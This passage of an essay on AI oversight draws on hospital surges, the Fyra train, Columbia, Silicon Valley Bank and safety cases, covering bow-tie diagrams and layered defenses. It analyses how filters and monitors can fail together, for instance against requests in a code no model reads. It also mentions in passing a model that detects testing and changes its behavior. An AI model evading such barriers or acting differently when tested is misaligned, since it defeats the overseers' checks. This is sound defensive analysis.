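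Stephens and colleagues observed the same mixture in everyday dealings between emergency departments and other hospital units. Some units coped by reorganizing their own work, while others protected themselves in ways that made things harder for other units. One intensive care unit delayed or refused emergency patients until the emergency department had finished their laboratory tests or intensive treatments. It may have done so because of a rule requiring one nurse per patient. This kept the unit within its limits, but critically ill patients do worse when they wait longer for intensive care.

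Such moves can provoke retaliation. When wards delayed taking patients, one emergency department moved admitted patients into the wards' hallways without asking. This does not seem to have harmed patients, since a study of the tactic found no worse outcomes, but the hospital as a whole gained no beds or nurses.

Another hospital found a better arrangement. Its emergency department gave up one of its five treatment areas to hold patients waiting for a ward bed, and the inpatient services agreed to supply the nurses. The emergency department lost space but got staff back, and the wards had somewhere to put patients when beds ran short. Stephens and colleagues think units are more likely to cooperate like this when they can predict how their neighbors will react. They leave open whether a sudden surge pushes units back towards protecting themselves, and suggest that agreements made beforehand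 might prevent this.

An evaluator with too many models to test could refuse to start until each laboratory had done more of the testing itself. This would shorten the evaluator's queue but give part of the independent check to the company selling the model. A shared pool of staff would be closer to the fifth treatment area. For example, two evaluators could jointly staff a small team that either could call on, or a laboratory could supply engineers to set up its model while the evaluator kept control of the tests.

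Hospitals can lend each other staff and equipment more easily than AI organizations could. An ambulance stretcher can carry any patient, and a nurse can learn the basics of burn care on the spot, as nurses did in Taiwan. But testing software built around one company's model may not work with another's, and laboratories treat details of their models as trade secrets. METR's study of Anthropic contained redactions even though it involved only one evaluator, which already had an agreement with the company. Borrowing specialists from a rival laboratory would raise much greater objections.

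### Surges that end and jumps that stay

By two in the morning, five and a half hours after the explosion, all four Taiwanese emergency departments had resumed regular work. But much of the burden had moved to the wards, where the burn patients now needed care, and senior managers had to organize special teams to change their dressings over the following days.

This makes recovery difficult to measure. Chuang and colleagues calculated how quickly each department emptied, but they left the result out of their ranking because the hospitals had handled their other patients so differently. During the emergency, Taipei Hospital admitted 36 patients who had not been hurt in the explosion, while Mackay Memorial admitted 13. An AI evaluator could also appear to recover quickly if it cleared a backlog by waiving its slowest tests, but the untested risks would pass to whoever used the models.

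The comparison with AI is weakest on duration. The patients eventually stopped arriving, and staff can work through one night and reconstruct a day's missing records. A capability jump lasts, because once one model has an ability, later models are likely to have it too, including those of other companies. At the latest pace METR has measured, an evaluator that took six months to recover from one jump would then face models that could do tasks about three times as long.

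The explosion was also a known kind of emergency, though on a larger scale than hospitals were used to. Taipei Hospital had no burn specialists, but its surgical director could follow an existing protocol for emergency burn care. An AI evaluator may have no such protocol when a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behavior.

Hospitals under chronic pressure may therefore be a better guide to AI than hospitals after a disaster. Stephens and colleagues describe an emergency department that had to hold psychiatric patients for long periods because budget cuts had left the psychiatric wards short of resources. The department created a separate unit where one nurse could watch up to six of these patients. It also relaxed its standards for discharging mental health patients at weekends, when insurance policies made it hard to get them admitted. The new unit was a lasting redesign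 that used fewer staff. With the weekend discharges, the department eased the pressure by accepting more risk, and such an arrangement can become routine without anyone deciding that the risk is acceptable.

A shortened test that evaluators introduce for one urgent launch could likewise become the standard test if the next launch is just as urgent. To prevent this, an evaluator could give every emergency shortcut an expiry date, after which someone must either restore the old practice or openly defend the new one. Hospitals often lack such discipline. Page, Irving and colleagues, in *Strategies for adapting under pressure*, note that clinicians and managers usually improvise their adaptations and don't coordinate them across teams. They interviewed 20 senior intensive care staff at four British hospitals, aiming to eventually replace this improvisation with strategies that teams could share.

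These cases also can't show how often the moves fail. The Taiwanese response attracted attention partly because so few people died, but the victims were on average 23 years old, and young people tend to survive burns better than older people. The 15 deaths are a total for all 36 hospitals, so they can't show whether any particular move saved lives. Deary, Walker and Woods began studying the transportation company before Sandy, so they did not choose it for how it handled that storm. But Woods describes it as highly adaptive, and without a more rigid competitor to compare it with, we can't rule out that some of its success came from luck or from the long warning that a hurricane gives.

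Researchers could learn more from the Taiwanese hospitals that Chuang and colleagues did not study in detail. They could compare departments that had similar warning and similar numbers of badly burned patients but acted at different times, and count deaths and treatment errors as well as hours of overload. AI evaluators could collect similar evidence about themselves by recording each time they borrowed staff, dropped a test or raised an early alarm, including times when it didn't help.

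## When overseers missed the change or collapsed

AI oversight has already had failures, such as the July 2026 breach of OpenAI's infrastructure, but investigators have had far longer to study older failures in other fields. Supervisors fell behind what they supervised in three of these, which involved a Dutch high-speed train, the space shuttle Columbia and Silicon Valley Bank. Official inquiries into all three obtained internal records that outsiders do not normally see.

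### A train that the authorities hardly inspected

The Fyra was a high-speed rail service between Amsterdam and Brussels. It opened on 9 December 2012 with a new train, the V250, which the manufacturer had delivered five years late. On 17 January 2013, the operators took every V250 out of service. One train had lost a base plate because of ice, and others kept breaking down.

Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues (2021), in *Graceful extensibility in asset management*, trace the problems back more than a decade. The Dutch and Belgian railway operators had little experience of building high-speed trains, and only one manufacturer was left in the bidding. To pass on the risk, the operators signed a turnkey contract, under which the manufacturer designs and builds the trains and delivers them ready for use at a fixed price and date. This gave the operators much less chance to watch the design and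 testing, so they learned late about problems with maintaining and running the trains.

The Dutch body that authorized the V250 did not inspect any of the trains. It relied solely on the findings of a "notified body", an organization that checks trains against European standards. The notified body had not inspected every train. Each V250 had its own faults, so checking some of them gave limited information about the rest.

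AI oversight has similar chains of trust. METR relied partly on OpenAI's own answers about GPT-5, though unlike the Dutch authority it also did its own testing. A regulator that accepted METR's conclusion without checking anything itself would be relying indirectly on some of those answers.

More inspection would not have caught every fault, because some appear only in heavy daily use. The railway had already learned this in April 2011, when another type of train on the Amsterdam–Breda route began failing a week after it entered service. New trains therefore need a fallback, but the operators canceled the existing Amsterdam–Brussels service when the Fyra started running.

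Once the breakdowns began, the operators tried to extend their capacity by setting up a helpdesk for drivers, putting extra staff on platforms and making more track available. But fixed plans and legal agreements limited what they could change, and the disruption grew faster than they found and applied solutions, a pattern Woods calls decompensation.

### The first test of Woods's theory

Moerman and colleagues used the Fyra for the first empirical test of graceful extensibility. They gathered videos, internal memos, and published and unpublished reports, including evidence from a Dutch parliamentary inquiry. They coded 430 items and narrowed them to the 176 that were relevant to the theory. They then broke Woods's ten proto-theorems into 24 sub-patterns and found that 21 of them matched what had happened.

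The three that did not fully match all concern how close an organization is to its limits. Nobody on the project tracked capacity for maneuver, and the researchers thought this was understandable because there is no measure for it. Nobody assessed risk by comparing remaining capacity with upcoming demands. The researchers also found no evidence for Woods's distinction between base and extended capacity.

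These are some of the theory's most distinctive claims. Many of the matches involve claims that other theories of organizations share, such as that partners pursue conflicting goals and that managers under pressure are too optimistic. The score of 21 out of 24 therefore overstates the support for what is new in Woods's theory.

Some of the matches also rest on very little evidence. Only about 2% of the items (three or four) concerned the claim that no position in a network is best. Moerman and colleagues counted that claim as a match, even though the official evaluation favored something close to the opposite, a central "system integrator" in control of the whole project. One researcher did all the coding, and the railway organization reviewed it, but no second independent researcher did. Moerman and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias may have affected the results. They didn't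 test any rival theory.

They also chose the Fyra because it had failed. Such a case can show that Woods's concepts fit events outside the fields he mostly studied. It could also have counted against the theory, for example if the organizations had shared spare capacity freely and the service had collapsed anyway. But it can't show that the patterns cause failure, because conflicting goals and optimism may be just as common in train projects that succeed. To find out, researchers would need to code successful projects the same way.

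The study also cannot show that organizations with more capacity for maneuver fail less often, because nobody measured that capacity. Moerman and colleagues still recommend using it as a performance indicator.

### Columbia and the missing fresh look

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. Just over 80 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Cameras recorded the impact, and engineers were studying the film by the next day. NASA had about two weeks to work out how bad the damage was. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts.

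Woods's *Creating Foresight* (2005) draws on the Columbia accident investigation to explain how NASA missed the danger. The agency was under heavy pressure to keep to its schedule because it had promised to finish a major stage of the International Space Station by February 2004. Woods notes in *How to Design a Safety Organization* that a 2000 report on failed Mars missions had described the same process. The push to be "faster, better, cheaper", combined with poor feedback about shrinking safety margins, had led managers to accept more and more risk without meaning to. NASA had this diagnosis almost three years before Columbia's last flight, although it concerned a different program.

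NASA managers had also grown used to dismissing foam damage as something to repair between flights. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow for foam strikes, but foam had hit shuttles on many flights and the crews had come home safely. In October 2002, a large piece from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters on the shuttle Atlantis. Managers asked for an analysis but let flights continue before it was finished.

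The engineers who assessed the foam strike on Columbia had no clear authority, and managers did not pursue their requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. The engineers relied instead on a computer model called Crater, which earlier staff had calibrated with debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. *Mission out of Control* (2024), a presentation on NASA's accidents, calls the model "woefully inadequate". Crater predicted serious damage, but the engineers discounted the result because the model had exaggerated damage before. The summary that senior managers heard left out much of the engineers' uncertainty.

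Woods also stresses that nobody took a fresh look at the new strike. The program's own managers judged it, and they had already accepted the earlier ones. The engineers couldn't get the pictures without evidence of damage, which they needed the pictures to find.

Managers also doubted that the crew could do anything about a damaged wing, so the pictures seemed less useful. The investigators later concluded that a rescue by Atlantis might have been possible, though very risky.

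It is easy to judge NASA unfairly. Ed Rogers says on a NASA podcast that, in hindsight, it is easier to see what broke than how an organization got there. At the time, a long run of harmless foam strikes was real evidence that another would be harmless. But asking for pictures would have been sensible even if the wing had turned out to be fine, so this criticism doesn't rely on hindsight. Rogers suggests making senior managers responsible for monitoring the decision-making process itself. The investigation board likewise wrote that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

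### A bank that outgrew its supervisors

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and the investors who funded them. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* reports that the bank's assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were uninsured, and it had put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed it.

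The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was the bank's main federal supervisor and published a review of its own performance that April. According to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), staff who had not directly supervised the bank wrote the review in under seven weeks, with full access to the supervisory record. They weren't doing a resilience engineering study or looking for saturation or brittleness, so any reading of the review in Woods's terms is an interpretation.

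Supervision of Silicon Valley Bank decreased as the bank grew. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* reports that scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the pandemic. In 2018, the Fed also raised the asset threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years.

When the bank crossed the line in 2021, the Federal Reserve had no defined plan for the transfer, and staff described a "cliff effect". The San Francisco office responsible for the bank asked for 12 more people in March, after the transfer, and got approval in June. Supervisors had not stepped up their oversight earlier, partly because policymakers worried that they would apply large-bank rules too soon. An AI regulator would create a similar effect if it waited for a model to cross a capability threshold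 before hiring people who understand it.

The new team soon found serious problems, but acted on them slowly:

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Weak planning for cash shortages | Issued six findings but left ratings unchanged |
| May 2022 | An ineffective board, risk program and internal audit | Issued three findings that demanded immediate attention |
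| August 2022 | Governance fell below the required standard | Downgraded the bank, then planned an enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest-rate risk | Issued a finding and planned another downgrade |
| December 2022 | Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year | Sent a memo to senior officials |
| February 2023 | The bank had "significant safety and soundness risks" | Briefed the Fed's Board |
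| 10 March 2023 | The bank had failed | The enforcement agreement was still a draft |

The team had considered the governance downgrade in late 2021, but the Fed's staff decided they did not yet have enough support for it, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before. Many of the people the reviewers interviewed said that the burden of proof had shifted from banks to supervisors. Enforcement also needed agreement from several offices, and the draft was held up while they considered whether upcoming examinations would add to it.

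Some of the measures were also misleading. Supervisors of smaller banks commonly compared a bank's core deposits with its total assets. Silicon Valley Bank's funding looked stable on this measure, although depositors can empty large uninsured accounts very quickly. When the bank's managers exceeded their own limit on interest-rate risk, they changed the model's assumptions about deposits instead of reducing the risk. One of the bank's directors told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth, but the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* concludes that the bank's controls had not been suitable even when it was a $50 billion firm.

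The Board staff who checked the supervisors were also reassured. They rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022 and praised the team assigned to Silicon Valley Bank. The praise had some basis because the team was finding problems that its predecessors had missed or underrated, but finding problems was no longer what held supervision back.

The final collapse was much faster than the Fed's procedures. In 2008 Washington Mutual, another large American bank, lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days. Silicon Valley Bank lost more than twice that in one day. By then the Fed had spent over seven months on an agreement that it never delivered.

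People still disagree about why the supervisors were so slow. The April 2023 review partly blames looser rules and less assertive supervision after 2018, though it says the effect is hard to judge. The Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that supervision had not evolved with the bank's risks. The law firm Davis Polk (2023) argued that if the inspector general was right about the causes, weakening banks' procedural protections would be a mistake.

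In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced the first findings of an outside review by the consultancy Starling. Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says* reports that it blames a "culture of risk aversion" and diffuse decision-making among supervisors, not deregulation. These initial findings mostly reassessed three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*. A later report from Starling drew on interviews with 16 employees of the San Francisco Fed, writes McMurray, in *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?*

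Both accounts come from interested parties. The Fed's own staff wrote the 2023 review. In a letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that Starling appeared to have deep connections to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 deregulation, and that Bowman had voted for it. But both sides agree on the point that matters most for oversight, that supervisors knew of major weaknesses months before the failure. Bowman has said they knew at least nine months before, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026), and the 2023 review dates some of the warnings even earlier.

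### Why knowledge did not change the decision

The Dutch authority did not know the trains' condition because it had not checked. The manufacturer did not share everything it knew about defects, and the operators knew about failures in trials but opened the service anyway. At NASA, engineers suspected damage, but the managers who could have obtained pictures saw no need for them. The Fed's supervisors had recorded the bank's weaknesses and reported them to both the bank and their own superiors, but could not act on them in time.

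A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. A legal right to examine AI models would help a regulator in the Dutch authority's position, but the Fed already had comparable access to the banks it supervised. Extra examiners helped the Fed find more problems, but it still didn't act on them quickly enough. An AI laboratory that hires more testers after a surprise could also find more problems and still act too slowly if its delays come from executives who want more evidence.

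At both NASA and the Fed, an earlier good result meant that anyone who was worried had to show that something had changed. Previous shuttles had survived foam strikes, and Silicon Valley Bank had a recent satisfactory rating. The same could happen to an evaluator whose last assessment of a laboratory's models was reassuring. Expecting the laboratory to show that its new model is still safe would help, but it would also produce more false alarms. These three cases can't show how many, because investigators studied them after the danger had proved real. Similar banks had about ten open findings each, so even the 31 at Silicon Valley Bank when it failed were not proof of imminent collapse.

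The lack of a fallback probably also made people less willing to act. Without the old train service, withdrawing the Fyra meant stranding passengers. Without a rescue plan, pictures that might show damage to Columbia's wing seemed of little use to NASA. But the Fed had the mild option of lowering the bank's rating, and it still took nine months to do so after its first serious findings on the bank's cash planning.

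## How barrier-based safety cases work

A safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the danger. At NASA and the Federal Reserve, that burden fell on the people who suspected danger, and no one would act until they had proved it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that developers in aviation, medical devices and defense software must demonstrate that their product stays within a maximum level of risk set by a regulator. The regulator can reject a weak demonstration without showing that an accident is coming.

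### From reactors to oil platforms

Britain's nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases formally. Nuclear plants there have needed a license since 1965, and an adequate safety case is a standard condition of that license. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces how the practice spread, often after a disaster. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and there was a toxic release at Seveso in Italy in 1976. From 1984, British manufacturers who handled dangerous substances in bulk had to write similar reports on what could go wrong and how they would control it.

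The offshore oil industry was still outside this system in July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should submit a safety case for every installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations followed in 1992. After November 1995, nobody could legally run a platform or drilling rig in British waters unless the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

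Older safety law often told companies exactly what to do. British rules of 1965, for example, required an appointed person to inspect and test every safety device on a power press after anyone set its tools. A safety case lets the operator choose its own precautions, because the operator knows the installation better than any inspector can. But once the regulator accepts the case, the operator commits an offense by running the installation any other way. This arrangement could suit an AI regulator that doesn't know how to make a model safe. The regulator could require the developer to explain how it will keep the model safe and then enforce those precautions, though judging the explanation would still take considerable expertise.

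### What a safety case contains

Many safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system, and an argument as the reasoning that connects a claim to its evidence. A laboratory that wanted to release a new coding model might write something like this:

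| Part | Purpose | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | What the developer wants others to accept | Offering the model on the company's servers for six months carries an acceptably low risk of a serious cyberattack |
| Sub-claims | Smaller statements that someone can check | A novice using the model can't break into a well-defended network; filters stop most requests for attack code |
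| Argument | Why the evidence supports the sub-claims, and why they are enough | Skilled attackers gain little from the model, and novices would need many requests, which the filters would catch |
| Evidence | Facts that the argument relies on | Results from practice networks; records of attempts to defeat the filters |
| Assumptions | What the argument takes for granted | Testers drew out the model's full ability; nobody has stolen a copy |
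| Operating limits | Conditions under which the top claim holds | No public download; filters always on; no agent runs unattended for more than eight hours |

A safety case can easily leave out the argument that connects its evidence to its claim. A low score on a hacking test doesn't show that a release is safe until someone explains why the test resembles a real attack and why the score is low enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) found this gap in a published template for AI, which gave only evidence, and no argument, for the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack.

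A capability surprise often weakens a safety case by showing that one of its assumptions is false. OpenAI tripled an old model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings. If an outsider did the same on a hacking test, the assumption that testers had drawn out the model's full ability would be false, and the sub-claim about novices would lose its support, even though nobody had changed the model. If the developer has written the assumption down, a reader can at least trace which claims depend on it.

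The word "acceptably" also needs a definition. British regulators ask operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding precautions until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues point out that the usual method of weighing probability against severity is hard to apply to AI, because even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe seems to carry infinite weight. They think the British standard eases this problem. But if the harm is unlimited, any reduction in its probability would justify unlimited cost, so someone still has to decide how much risk is tolerable.

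### Bow-ties and layers of defense

Safety engineers often plan their barriers with a bow-tie diagram. The knot in the middle is the moment when people lose control of a hazard, such as a gas leak on an oil platform. Paths run from possible causes on the left, such as corrosion or a botched repair, through the knot to possible harms on the right, such as an explosion or smoke in the living quarters. Engineers draw each barrier across the path it blocks. Inspections and work permits go on the left because they help prevent the leak, while shutdown valves, fire walls and lifeboats go on the right because they limit the harm.

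For an AI laboratory, the knot might be the moment when an attacker obtains working attack code from a model. The attacker could do this by disguising a harmful request or by stealing a copy of the model. Refusal training and filters guard against disguised requests, and computer security guards against theft. On the right-hand side, the laboratory can suspend the attacker's account and warn the owners of the vulnerable software so they can repair it.

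The diagram helps readers avoid the common mistake of counting all the barriers together. A laboratory might have six barriers but only one that would stop a thief, because a thief could run the stolen model without its filters.

Defense in depth means placing several barriers on the same path, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, Sakharov (2026) describes this for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. The probability of an accident is the probability of the initial fault multiplied by the probability of each later step, given the steps before it. A barrier on the left of the bow-tie lowers one of these probabilities, and one on the right makes the outcome less severe. Sakharov warns that simple multiplication can mislead when the steps depend on one another.

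Such a plan can also go wrong if analysts underestimate a hazard they have included. In September 2008, an electrical fault during tests at the collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. An earlier risk analysis had included a helium release, but the actual flow far exceeded the worst case the analysts had considered credible. CERN then reassessed the scenario and modified its protections. An AI laboratory could similarly include attack code in its bow-tie and still prepare for a much weaker attacker than the one its next model makes possible.

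### Four barriers and a common cause

Suppose a laboratory has four barriers between a harmful request and working attack code. It trains the model to refuse, filters the requests, filters the answers, and runs a monitor that cuts off suspicious conversations. Each barrier fails 1 time in 10, and the failures are independent, so that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that all four fail is then:

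1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

Now a capability jump makes each barrier fail 1 time in 3, perhaps because the new model can complete an attack from vaguer requests. The chance that all four fail rises to 1 in 81. Each barrier is a little over three times as likely to fail as before, but the combined risk is about 123 times as high. Out of 100,000 harmful requests, about 1,235 would succeed instead of 10.

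Independence is a strong assumption. A common-cause failure occurs when one event or weakness defeats several barriers at once. For example, all four might depend on versions of the same language model, none of which recognizes a request in a certain code. If *c* is the probability of the common cause and *p* is each barrier's failure rate the rest of the time, then:

chance of harm = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*⁴

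If a common cause defeats all the original barriers 1 time in 100, the probability of failure is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1 in 99. Even before the jump, that is about a hundred times the risk calculated by simple multiplication.

| Situation | Barriers fail independently | Common cause 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four barriers before the jump | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |
| Four barriers after the jump | 1 in 81 | 1 in 45 |
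| Before the jump, plus a fifth barrier with the same weakness | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Before the jump, plus a fifth barrier without that weakness | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |

When barriers share a common cause of failure, adding another of the same kind barely reduces the risk, but adding a different kind cuts it tenfold. Even a barrier that failed half the time would halve the risk, as long as the common cause didn't affect it. An identity check on customers might qualify, since it doesn't depend on any model understanding the request.

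Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, reach a similar conclusion about methods for making AI models behave safely. They compared seven methods with seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many weaknesses. They argue that researchers should often choose a method with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't cover filters or monitors.

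One of their seven conditions is extreme or sudden growth in capability, because a method may work up to some level of ability and fail beyond it. A jump can itself be the common cause, so the figure of 1 in 81 is optimistic. If the jump also raised the chance of a common cause to 1 in 10, about 1 harmful request in 9 would succeed.

Some evidence suggests that AI models fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the same program. Many of the versions shared failures. The paper also cites a finding that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A laboratory that upgraded all its filters to the newest model might therefore make each filter more reliable but a joint failure more likely.

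Testing each barrier separately would not reveal the problem. The laboratory would correctly measure four failure rates of about 1 in 10, multiply them, and report 1 in 10,000. If it instead ran a thousand varied attacks against the complete system, about ten would succeed, compared with none or perhaps one if the barriers failed independently. But this test reveals the problem only if the testers try the code that the models can't read. Real attacks also aren't random trials, because someone who finds a way through can repeat it and tell others.

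### What regulators gained offshore

The Health and Safety Executive, the regulator, published an early assessment of the offshore rules, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). By March of that year, its assessors had raised 588 serious concerns with operators. In one case, a drilling rig's owner had neither shown that the risks to people on board were tolerable nor committed to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig in Britain.

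In a limited sample, only about 10% of the assessors' concerns led to tangible safety improvements. The rest led operators to clarify their cases or supply more information. But operators had already made many changes while preparing their cases. Wilkinson describes one operator that moved its living quarters to a separate structure at the end of a 70-meter bridge. Another found long stretches of pressure-relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on modifications. Wilkinson thinks the main benefit of a safety case comes from preparing it.

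The Health and Safety Executive added up the expected deaths at 13 installations before and after planned improvements. The total fell from 4 a year to about 1.2, with most of the reduction on three old platforms. These figures came from the operators' own risk estimates, and the regulator acknowledged that other changes since Piper Alpha had probably contributed.

Better evidence is scarce. Sujan (2016) notes criticism that little evidence supports safety cases as a tool for regulators. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* defends safety cases but accepts that it is difficult to prove they have prevented an accident.

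The offshore system was also slow. Operators submitted 216 safety cases for existing installations by November 1993, and the regulator had two years to assess them. By March 1995, it had completed 92 of the 118 assessments planned by then. If AI progress continued at the pace METR most recently estimated, AI time horizons would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year assessment period.

Some operators submitted safety cases for new designs too late for the regulator's comments to have much effect. The Health and Safety Executive saw this as a dilemma, because the details emerge as a project develops, so a detailed case is almost bound to be late. An AI developer that waited for complete test results would have the same problem, since by then it would be close to launch.

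### Nimrod and paper safety

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. A recent safety case had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer and later a judge, investigated the accident and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave recalls that the aircraft's manufacturers wrote it without involving the people who flew and maintained the planes, few of whom knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The manufacturers had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one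 that destroyed the aircraft.

The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. NASA's managers had reasoned similarly about foam strikes. A safety case is supposed to challenge such an assumption, but the Nimrod's turned it into an official document. The aircraft might well have been safer without a safety case, if the absence of one had kept people worried.

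Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. The writers set out to show that a system was safe instead of looking for reasons why it might not be, and auditors checked whether the writers had followed the process. He proposed renaming the documents "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving operators and maintainers a major part in writing them. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

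His advice on who should write a safety case doesn't fully apply to AI. The Nimrod's manufacturers were too far from its daily use, whereas an AI laboratory builds and runs its own models. It has the necessary knowledge but also wants to sell the product. To address that conflict, Wilkinson calls for a competent, independent regulator with the power to prohibit an operation. Without one, a laboratory that voluntarily writes a safety case can also decide that the case is good enough.

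### How AI developers use safety cases

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out an influential framework for AI safety cases that describes four kinds of argument. A developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgment of AI advisers that had earned people's trust.

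An argument from inability is relatively simple to test, but it can stop being true when the next model arrives or when the same model gets better tools. The developer then has to rely on barriers or on the model's good behavior, and needs the evidence for this ready by the time the inability argument fails.

The UK's AI Security Institute built on this framework with a sketch of a safety case based on control and a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risks.

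The surrounding policies were still weak in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted partly from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse.

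Two of the weakest areas matter especially for safety cases. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, so "acceptably safe" has no clear meaning. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so their bow-ties would contain mainly familiar dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking.

Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases from the standpoint of established safety engineering. They mainly object that AI developers tend to start arguing for safety when a model is nearly ready for release. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues would have an AI safety case cover development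 decisions, such as those about training data, and monitoring after release.

The comparison with engines is imperfect because engineers generally know which design choices keep an engine from failing, whereas Lee and colleagues stress that developers discover a model's abilities after training it. Careful data choices may make a dangerous ability less likely without ruling it out. Starting earlier would still help with capability surprises, because a laboratory that had recorded its expectations for a half-trained model would notice sooner if the model exceeded them.

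Feakins and colleagues also question which harms count. Clymer and colleagues defined a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A developer that applied this definition strictly could leave a fault out of its safety case until the fault could cause harm on that scale, and so miss the small surprises that Woods wants organizations to investigate.

Some critics doubt that AI developers should write safety cases. Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who argues that the practice harms people's reasoning and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. This resembles Haddon-Cave's complaint about authors who start with the conclusion. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. That is good practice, but the Nimrod's safety case shows that an organization can write one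 without doing this.

### Keeping a safety case up to date

Because AI models and their uses change quickly, some researchers want developers to update safety cases continuously. Lee and colleagues propose software that links a safety case's claims to live measurements and test results. A developer would use one tool to build and revise the safety case, and a regulator or accredited reviewer would use another to check it. A shared registry would store each approved version so that overseers could trace changes.

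Suppose a laboratory's safety case relies on a March test in which novices using its model failed to break into a practice network. In June, an outside researcher gives the same model better tools and a novice succeeds. If the safety case is a paper document, someone has to remember which claims relied on the March test, but software with linked records could mark the sub-claim about novices and the top claim that depends on it as unsupported as soon as someone entered the new result.

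The laboratory would still have to decide quickly what to do. To avoid a delay like the Federal Reserve's over Silicon Valley Bank, it could attach an operating limit to each important claim in advance. For example, if the claim about novices lost its support, the model would stop running long tasks for new customers until reviewers had examined the result. Someone on duty would need the authority to apply the limit even if executives were still debating the evidence.

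Fresh evidence is harder to supply. Software can rerun an existing test on every new version of a model, but specialists have to build a harder test when the old one is no longer informative enough. Independent reviewers could also become a bottleneck, as the offshore regulator did. The short documents Haddon-Cave called for would help, because a reviewer can't reassess hundreds of pages overnight.

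Companies that build products on someone else's model have an additional problem. Lee and colleagues note that the model's owner may change it without notice, so the safety case may no longer describe the system in use. These companies would need the owner to announce each change and supply new test results before the change took effect.

It is unclear how well such a system would work during a capability jump. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, where risks are likely to change much more slowly than at a leading laboratory. Live measurements also cover only the claims already written. If a model gained a dangerous ability that the safety case did not cover, every linked test could keep passing. The laboratory would need a way for staff, customers and outside researchers to report behavior that the existing claims do not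 cover, and someone with time to investigate it.

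## When tests and thresholds stop giving answers

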